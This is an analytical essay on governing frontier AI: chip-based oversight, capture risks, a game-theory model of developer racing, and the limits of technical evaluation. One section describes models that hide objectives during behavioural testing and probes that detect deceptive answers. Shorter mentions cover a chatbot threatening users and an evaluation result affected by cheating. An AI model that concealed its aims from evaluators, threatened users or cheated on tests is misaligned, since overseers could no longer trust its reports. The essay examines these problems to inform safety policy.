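*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers the most ambitious plan, with four institutions that draw on nuclear precedents. Domestic regulators would require developers to give notice of large training runs, and might later require approval before each run. An international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would monitor those regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also pool frontier training in a joint public-private project.

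Chips give countries a reason to join an international plan, which most such plans lack. The chip supply is also more concentrated than the supply of controlled nuclear goods, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The September 2024 paper concedes that its scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training across many sites, made large stocks of chips unnecessary. Smuggling and Chinese chip-making also weaken the offer. The American government weakened it further by approving H200 sales to China without asking for inspections of Chinese training runs in return.

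| Design | How information moves | What sets the pace | Who settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review agency | Developers submit models; the agency publishes findings | 30 days before release, 72 hours in an emergency | The agency, then the courts |
| Checked limits | Companies report and auditors check | The next step waits for a safety condition | A qualified agency, in Amodei's version |
| Decision registers | Companies record decisions before acting | Published times for building and checking | Nobody, until a contract or law names someone |
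| Chip-based institutions | Developers give notice; inspectors audit data centres | Notice before a large training run | Domestic regulators, under international monitoring |

The designs are compatible. For example, a review agency would work better if companies kept decision registers, because the agency could see who knew about a problem and when. Only the chip-based plan gives other countries a reason to take part, but it would take the longest to build.

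### Capture, political misuse and delay

Interest groups have reason to influence any body strong enough to settle conflicts. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would face pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. He also doubts that one body could understand every risk of such a general technology. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body might attract more expertise, but it would bring the regulated companies even closer to the regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a public agency.

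Rasser answers that the system is already captured, and cites Amazon's part in the June order. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it with public money instead of industry fees, and make Congress renew it periodically. These precautions are sensible, but he overstates the case when he claims that an agency would necessarily carry less risk of capture than the current system. The June order lasted 18 days, whereas an agency that favoured established companies could use proper procedures to keep rivals out for years.

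The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* warns that a government with wide power to shut down models could punish companies whose models produce content it dislikes. It recommends a clear threshold for action and a judge to hear the case. As an example of a threshold, it cites a draft by Anthropic, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Even with clear numbers, the threshold is hard to apply because officials would have to predict what people will do with a model. A hostile official could justify a shutdown by predicting severe harm, so the judge is a more important safeguard than the threshold.

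*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the abilities that trigger a review as another protection. The government has done something similar with encryption exports for decades, publishing technical thresholds while keeping its methods for assessing products classified.

Rasser says a 30-day review would run largely alongside tests that developers already do, and that companies can plan for a known wait more easily than for a sudden shutdown. What happens if reviewers miss the deadline may matter more than how long they are given. Under Rasser's plan, the restrictions would lapse. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would let a developer release its model if the review ran late, and would never let the evaluator block a release. Such rules protect companies from a slow agency, but they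 also mean that Congress could disable the system by underfunding it. Rasser wants around $100 million a year for the testing centre, about ten times its present budget.

The default after a missed deadline could differ by type of release. Letting a developer release a hosted model is tolerable, because the agency can still order changes later. A release of open weights should wait for the agency's decision, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

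### Why developers race

A national agency can settle disputes among its own country's companies, but rivalry between countries remains. In September 2026 the leaders of several large developers said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. A two-player game shows how they could sincerely believe both. The numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better for the player.

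| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 each | Developer 0, rival 5 |
| Developer races | Developer 5, rival 0 | 2 each |

If the rival pauses, the developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and the rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

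Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 5 on anyone who races, and detects racing with probability q. The average payoffs from racing become:

against a rival that pauses: 5 − 5q

against a rival that races: 2 − 5q

At q = 0.2, racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 4, so neither side gains by breaking a joint pause when q is higher than that. Above q = 0.4, racing against a racing rival has a payoff below 0, and pausing is best whatever the rival does.

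When q is between 0.2 and 0.4, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether each developer trusts the other to pause. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) − 5q, so pausing is better when p is greater than 2 − 5q. At q = 0.3, pausing is better only if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause. At q = 0.25, the developer has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

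Larger fines reduce the need for detection. With a fine of 50, the two thresholds fall to 0.02 and 0.04. With a fine of 1, a joint pause would barely hold even if the regulator caught every violator.

Rivals who face each other repeatedly might keep to a joint pause without fines. If both will race permanently after either one cheats, the cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. The pause then holds as long as each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This only works if each side can see what the other did and there is a next round. If one burst of racing could produce AI that builds its own successors, the loser might never get a chance to retaliate.

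### When the regulator can fine only one side

An American regulator can fine an American developer but usually not a Chinese one. The fine doesn't change the foreign rival's payoffs, so the rival races however good detection is. The American developer then gets 0 if it pauses and an average of 2 − 5q if it races, where q is the chance of detection. At q = 0.3 it races and gets 0.5 on average, so the fine costs it money without slowing either developer. At q = 0.5 it pauses alone and gets 0, while the rival gets 5.

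This is the usual argument against slowing down at home, but it depends on how much the rival gains by racing alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose a lone racer with nobody to copy gets 3 instead of 5. The rival would then rather join the pause and get 4. If q is above 0.4, the developer pauses anyway and the rival knows this, so both pause, although the regulator can fine only one of them.

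Anthropic's claim that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3 suggests that followers gain from having a leader. It doesn't show that they would gain more from a joint pause than from racing on alone. A rival that could overtake a paused developer on its own would still have good reason to continue.

Withholding chips could take the place of the missing fine, but only if the supply depends on the rival's behaviour. Current American controls apply whether or not Chinese developers slow down, so they make both racing and pausing less attractive and give those developers no particular reason to pause. The Secure Chips Agreement would make the supply conditional, so the threat of losing it could change a rival's choice.

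### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, more than 100 others will follow, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company can end them.

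Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median forecast was two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A six-week pause by one developer can delay a capability by only days, because the capability arrives when any developer first reaches it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of being first, and that it would have led by one week. If Anthropic would have been first, its pause delays the capability by one week, until the runner-up reaches it. Otherwise, the pause causes no delay. The average delay is a little over two days, though this is not the forecasters' own calculation. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the pause.

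The estimate leaves out much of the delay's purpose. If better security prevents the theft of a model's weights, that could be worth far more than two days.

Outsiders can't confirm the delay directly, because only Anthropic knew the original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. That disclosure is decent evidence that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But outsiders can't tell whether the security work is finished when training resumes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry when he spoke to Fortune (2026) about earlier temporary slowdowns.

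Lifland's group welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland's group thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland's group therefore thinks domestic rules can't succeed without an international agreement, whereas on Amodei's view they could achieve most of what is needed.

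### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The international declarations of November 2026 are much weaker than such an agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

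The commitment to test adds little, because a signatory can decide that a test is not appropriate and remain in good standing. The alerts are more promising because they don't require anyone to slow down, and a warning can help the company that receives it, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts showed.

Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, and his office says Britain will pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It has no signatories yet, and the government has not described any penalty for breaking it. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20, though getting them to sign might require even vaguer promises.

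In the game, a declaration could lead developers to pause together when q is between 0.2 and 0.4, by making each more confident that the other will pause. Below 0.2 it would change nothing, because each would still gain by breaking its word. Neither document provides for the detection or penalties needed to raise q or the fine.

Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He instead proposes an international standards body, modelled partly on those in global finance. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe one of these, the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It develops common standards, while national authorities remain mostly responsible for regulating banks. An equivalent for AI could specify the tests that the Paris Call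 left to each signatory's judgment, and regulators with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could then require them.

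## What technical knowledge can and cannot decide

Regulators would disagree about some releases even if an international standards body told them all which tests to run on a new model. A release decision depends on what the model can do, how likely it is to cause harm, how much risk is acceptable, and who has the right to decide, and tests can answer only some of these questions.

### Four questions in one decision

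The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 involved all four.

| Question | What people disputed about Fable 5 | What a test could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Whether Amazon's technique unlocked hacking abilities that weaker models lacked | Most of the answer |
| How likely is harm? | Whether attackers would use the technique, and whether their targets could withstand it | Part of the answer |
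| How much risk is acceptable? | Whether the danger justified cutting off every customer | Nothing directly |
| Who may decide? | Whether export law gave the Commerce Department this power | Nothing |

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's account of the model's abilities in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But the letter is much weaker evidence than the results of testing several models on the same tasks would be.

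The likelihood of harm depends on much more than the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. No test of Fable 5 could measure how secure those systems were. The likelihood of harm also depends on what attackers already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one approach to open models that considers only their "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

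Even people who agree about the likelihood of harm can disagree about a release. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model would bring $300 million of benefits and that a serious attack would do $10 billion of harm. One official weighs a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of benefit, and would release the model if the chance of an attack is below 3 per cent. Another gives harm five times the weight, because the victims did not choose the risk, and would release it only below 0.6 per cent. If analysts put the chance at 1 per cent, the officials disagree, and a slightly better estimate won't settle the matter. New research could settle it without changing either official's values if it put the chance at 0.2 per cent, where both would release the model, or at 5 per cent, where neither would.

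*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares release policies using a mathematical model with some inputs that researchers can measure and others that they have to assume. For an open release with safeguards, the model multiplies the benefit to defenders by (1 − f), where f is the share lost because safeguards interfere with legitimate use, and multiplies opportunistic misuse by (1 − δ), where δ is the share that the safeguards deter. Researchers could try to estimate both f and δ. But the social cost of a catastrophe is an assumption, so the ranking of policies depends partly on a number that the model's user has to supply.

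The right to decide is a matter of law and politics, so a perfect test would not have solved two problems in the Fable 5 case. The Atlantic Council points out that the United States has no clear public process for restricting access to a private company's model. The government also privately negotiated the terms for restoring Fable 5, so the next developer won't know what to expect.

### The case for technical work

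Governments often lack the technical means to carry out their policies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Policymakers had taken up the idea although nobody knew whether existing methods could meet their goals.

Reuel and colleagues defined technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. This work can identify problems that need a response, such as better video generation making convincing fakes more likely. It can inform a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure. It can also make new policies possible, for instance by giving auditors a reliable way to test a model without seeing its weights.

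"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts the problems by six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, turning principles into working procedures, and monitoring the wider industry. Several of these have advanced since 2024. One listed problem was checking a chip's location, and Nvidia now plans to require such checks from some customers. Access for auditors has also improved, at least for the METR staff working inside Anthropic. Progress on measurement has been more mixed. Testers can now estimate how far one model trails another, but they still don't know how often their tests miss a dangerous model.

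Later work has applied the field to particular problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development, including secure hardware, site inspections and records of compute use. A country would find it harder to cheat on several layers than on one. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies the same six capacities to diplomacy, and recommends checking how a system is built and used instead of trying to verify outcomes afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research priorities by policy area, so that officials can see which research is relevant to their work.

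*Building technology to drive AI governance* contends that obstacles to governance are often fundamentally technical, because "we can't regulate what we can't measure". This is true of a compute threshold, which is useless if nobody can count the compute, but false as a general rule. Courts have long decided whether people took reasonable care, which has no unit of measurement.

Reuel and colleagues warned against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values, and wrote that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some solutions would also create new dangers. For example, hardware that lets a government monitor the largest training runs might also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

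### A policy that a technical limit rules out

Technical knowledge is most decisive when it shows that a policy can't work. Suppose a legislator proposes letting developers release a model once standard behavioural tests show that it has no hidden objective, meaning an aim it secretly pursues. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain that such tests cannot show this, because a model that hides an aim throughout testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

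In the earlier illustrative example, 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and the test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If the dangerous models behave exactly like harmless ones during the test, it flags 10 per cent of them too, so 90 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones pass. A model that passes is 10 per cent likely to be dangerous, the same as before the test, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

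Real models may conceal their aims less perfectly, and if so, tests have some value. Tests can also show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a practice network, because the model demonstrates it during the test. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as claims about limits on demographic bias.

Evidence from inside the model might reveal more. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But probes need access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack, and they may do worse on forms of deception that researchers haven't anticipated. Seth and Sankarapu think methods of this kind are not yet mature enough to verify such claims alone.

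The limit therefore rules out certifying a model by behavioural tests alone, but legislators still have to decide what to do instead. They could require access to the model's internals, confine the model to uses in which a hidden aim could do little damage, or accept the remaining risk. Engineers can estimate what each option would cost and how well it might work, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

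### Craft and practical wisdom

Philosophers and political scientists have long argued that choosing well among such options is a skill of its own. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished craft, or knowing how to make something, from practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He observed that young people can be good at geometry but seldom have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular cases and takes experience. Engineers can use their craft to build an accurate location check for chips, but it takes practical wisdom to decide whether to impose it on Malaysian data centres, which might then turn to Chinese suppliers.

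In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials often can't follow Tinbergen's rule and fix their targets before they choose instruments, because they discover how much they value one goal against another only when they choose between specific policies. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one and correct it later.

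This method also lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the US Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they wanted to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Chip controls may similarly attract both people who want to beat China and people who want AI to develop more slowly.

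Lindblom's method of muddling through works badly when a step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. Yehezkel Dror, a scholar of public policy, objected in 1964 that the method also depends on problems staying much the same from year to year, so that past experience remains a good guide. The problems AI raises change too much to meet that condition. The method suits reporting deadlines and audit rules better than it suits the open release of a dangerous model.

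James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) warns about what officials miss when they rely on measurement. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which made the timber easy to count and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones suffered, partly because the foresters had cleared away the plants and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott contrasted such schemes with the practical knowledge that people gain by working in one place. For example, a national plan might assume that every hospital can install a repair overnight, while a technician at one hospital knows that its only scanner runs all night.

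### Judgement that nobody can check

Anyone who wants officials to rely on practical wisdom has to explain how outsiders could tell it from favouritism. Companies have a lot of local knowledge and can meet officials more often than a hospital can. An official who has simply accepted a company's version of events can call the result a balanced judgement, and critics will find it hard to show otherwise if nobody measured anything.

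This is the best argument for measurement, and the June order supports it. Transformer notes that the decision followed no formal testing process and applied no agreed threshold. With a shared severity scale for jailbreaks, outsiders who suspected a political motive would at least have had a claim to check.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes a similar pressure on the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works. The Corps made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform after railways, utilities and rival agencies challenged its projects. Its engineers could still exercise judgement, but these powerful opponents no longer trusted it.

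Companies can also skew a measure in their favour, for instance by publishing only the tests on which their models do well. But critics can repeat or dispute a published test, which they can't do with a private judgement. A sensible compromise would let officials depart from a published measure if they explained why in public. They could then take account of the hospital's scanner, and outsiders could see how often the exceptions favoured the same company.

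### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Officials who need measurements also have to decide whether to act before they have them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that any highly committal AI policy should rest on strong evidence of the risks behind it.

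Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such demands can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. They compared them to the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research before any regulation. They pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that the 2024 article did not disclose, though a later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing. The affiliations affect how much trust the article deserves, but they do not refute its argument.

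The more important objection is that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine successful flights before breaking apart on its tenth.

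Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, such as releasing it, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register the model or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules are meant to provide the missing information.

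One paper lists 15 process rules and checks which of them seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States only one, a government testing institute. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring incident reports or other disclosures. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions had a rule letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Liability gives companies a reason not to write down dangers, and such a rule, together with a duty to keep safety documents, could weaken that incentive.

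By June 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues counts historical cases, simulations and adversarial tests, as well as harms that have already happened, as evidence. It recommends policies that generate more evidence, including disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. Most of these policies also appear on Casper and colleagues' list.

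Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is fair for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Yearly audits and repeated reports are more burdensome, and they produce little useful evidence if the office that receives them has nobody qualified to read them. Substantive rules for irreversible decisions are harder to agree on. A government that waits for strong evidence about an open release may get it only after people have downloaded the weights. How long it should wait depends on how much risk is acceptable, which better evidence rules cannot determine.

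### Tools in search of problems

Evidence also comes from people who have spent years working on a particular tool. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons (2014), in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation*, studied the network of economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses that promoted emissions trading. They called such a network an instrument constituency. Its members expect the tool to work and to bring them jobs, contracts or influence. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett (2016), in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, developed the idea that these groups look for new problems to apply their tool to.

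If compute governance has such a constituency, we would expect its supporters to keep proposing chip controls as the problem changes. There is some sign of this. The main American controls of 2022 targeted China, but later proposals used chips to enforce domestic safety rules and international agreements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification as a way for two rivals to slow down without trusting each other, and traces the field to a paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks.

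*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes chip-level controls to address the risks of open models. New chips would have a built-in way to prove their identity and state, and the share of uncontrolled chips would fall as old ones wore out. The paper acknowledges that this would take a long time and that some systems run offline. The proposal makes sense for models that need a data centre, but it would do little about a model that runs on a laptop. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) is more restrained and expects export controls to work only at certain chokepoints.

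Chips may keep appearing in proposals for the innocent reason that they are unusually easy to count and control. The proposals also came from different people, and some compute specialists, such as Heim and Koessler, have argued against overusing compute.

Career moves are at best weak evidence of a group devoted to compute. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places where people from its programmes had gone to work. People who make such moves can take a favoured idea with them, but GovAI studies many policy instruments, not only compute controls.

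Model evaluations partly fit the theory. A growing number of organisations depend on demand for tests, and governments now use tests to support claims about hidden objectives, though tests are badly suited to this. But Seth and Sankarapu explain this use without reference to a constituency. In their account, developers want to release models quickly, countries want to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Evaluators have also publicised weaknesses in their own work, which a group interested only in selling tests probably would not have done. METR, for example, reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating.

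The theory is therefore more useful as a warning than as a diagnosis. Emissions trading and chip controls might be good policies no matter who promoted them. An official can ask a tool's supporters which problems it would not solve, and should be wary if they can't name any.

### AI systems as policy analysts

An official might ask an AI system to predict what a policy will do, hoping to avoid these human loyalties. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions using 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents. The AI must predict whether a proposal will pass, which of 34 kinds of interested party it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. Human annotators coded 679 cases, and another AI labelled 4,235 further records, which the researchers used mainly for training.

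If a model's training data includes what happened to a law, the model can reproduce that outcome instead of predicting it. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, as the main predictor and tested it on cases from 2024 or later. They also tried several ways of organising the analysis.

| Task | What the AI used or how it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will it pass? | A simple statistical rule based only on jurisdiction | 0.86 |
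| | The proposal alone | 0.80 |
| | The proposal and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |
| Whom will it affect? | One analysis of all parties together | 0.39 |
| | A separate AI agent for each party | 0.28 |
| Will it help or harm them? | One analysis of all parties together | 0.77 |
| | A separate AI agent for each party | 0.65 |
| | Separate agents after three rounds of discussion | 0.70 |

A perfect score is 1 on every task. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first task. The scores for the other two penalise both missed effects and false alarms, so they are not comparable with the first task's score.

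A proposal's origin alone predicted whether it would pass almost as well as the best AI method did. The test was also weak on failed proposals, because the researchers could find only three recent enough that the AI could not have remembered the outcome. They have recorded 68 predictions about pending measures and plan to check them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The AI was better at predicting whether a policy would help or harm a known party than at identifying whom it would affect. That is a serious weakness, since officials may most need help noticing people a proposal never mentions. Training on past records improved the results. A small model's score for predicting help or harm rose from 0.60 to 0.72, and a trained model scored 0.62 at identifying affected parties. Newer models might do better, but they are harder to test fairly because their training data may include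 the outcomes.

Le and colleagues also simulated bargaining over the 2022 chip controls, with 13 AI agents representing governments, companies and other interests. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties. When the researchers told the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both, a difference the researchers attribute to the instruction. An analyst could therefore make cooperation look either hopeless or within reach by changing the prompt.

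The system can also add up a policy's effects, counting each benefit as plus one and each harm as minus one. For the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, the totals were −3 for the economy and public finances and +2 for labour. Under this method, a small gain for one party cancels a large loss for another. Before using the totals, an official would have to decide whether those gains and losses deserved equal weight.
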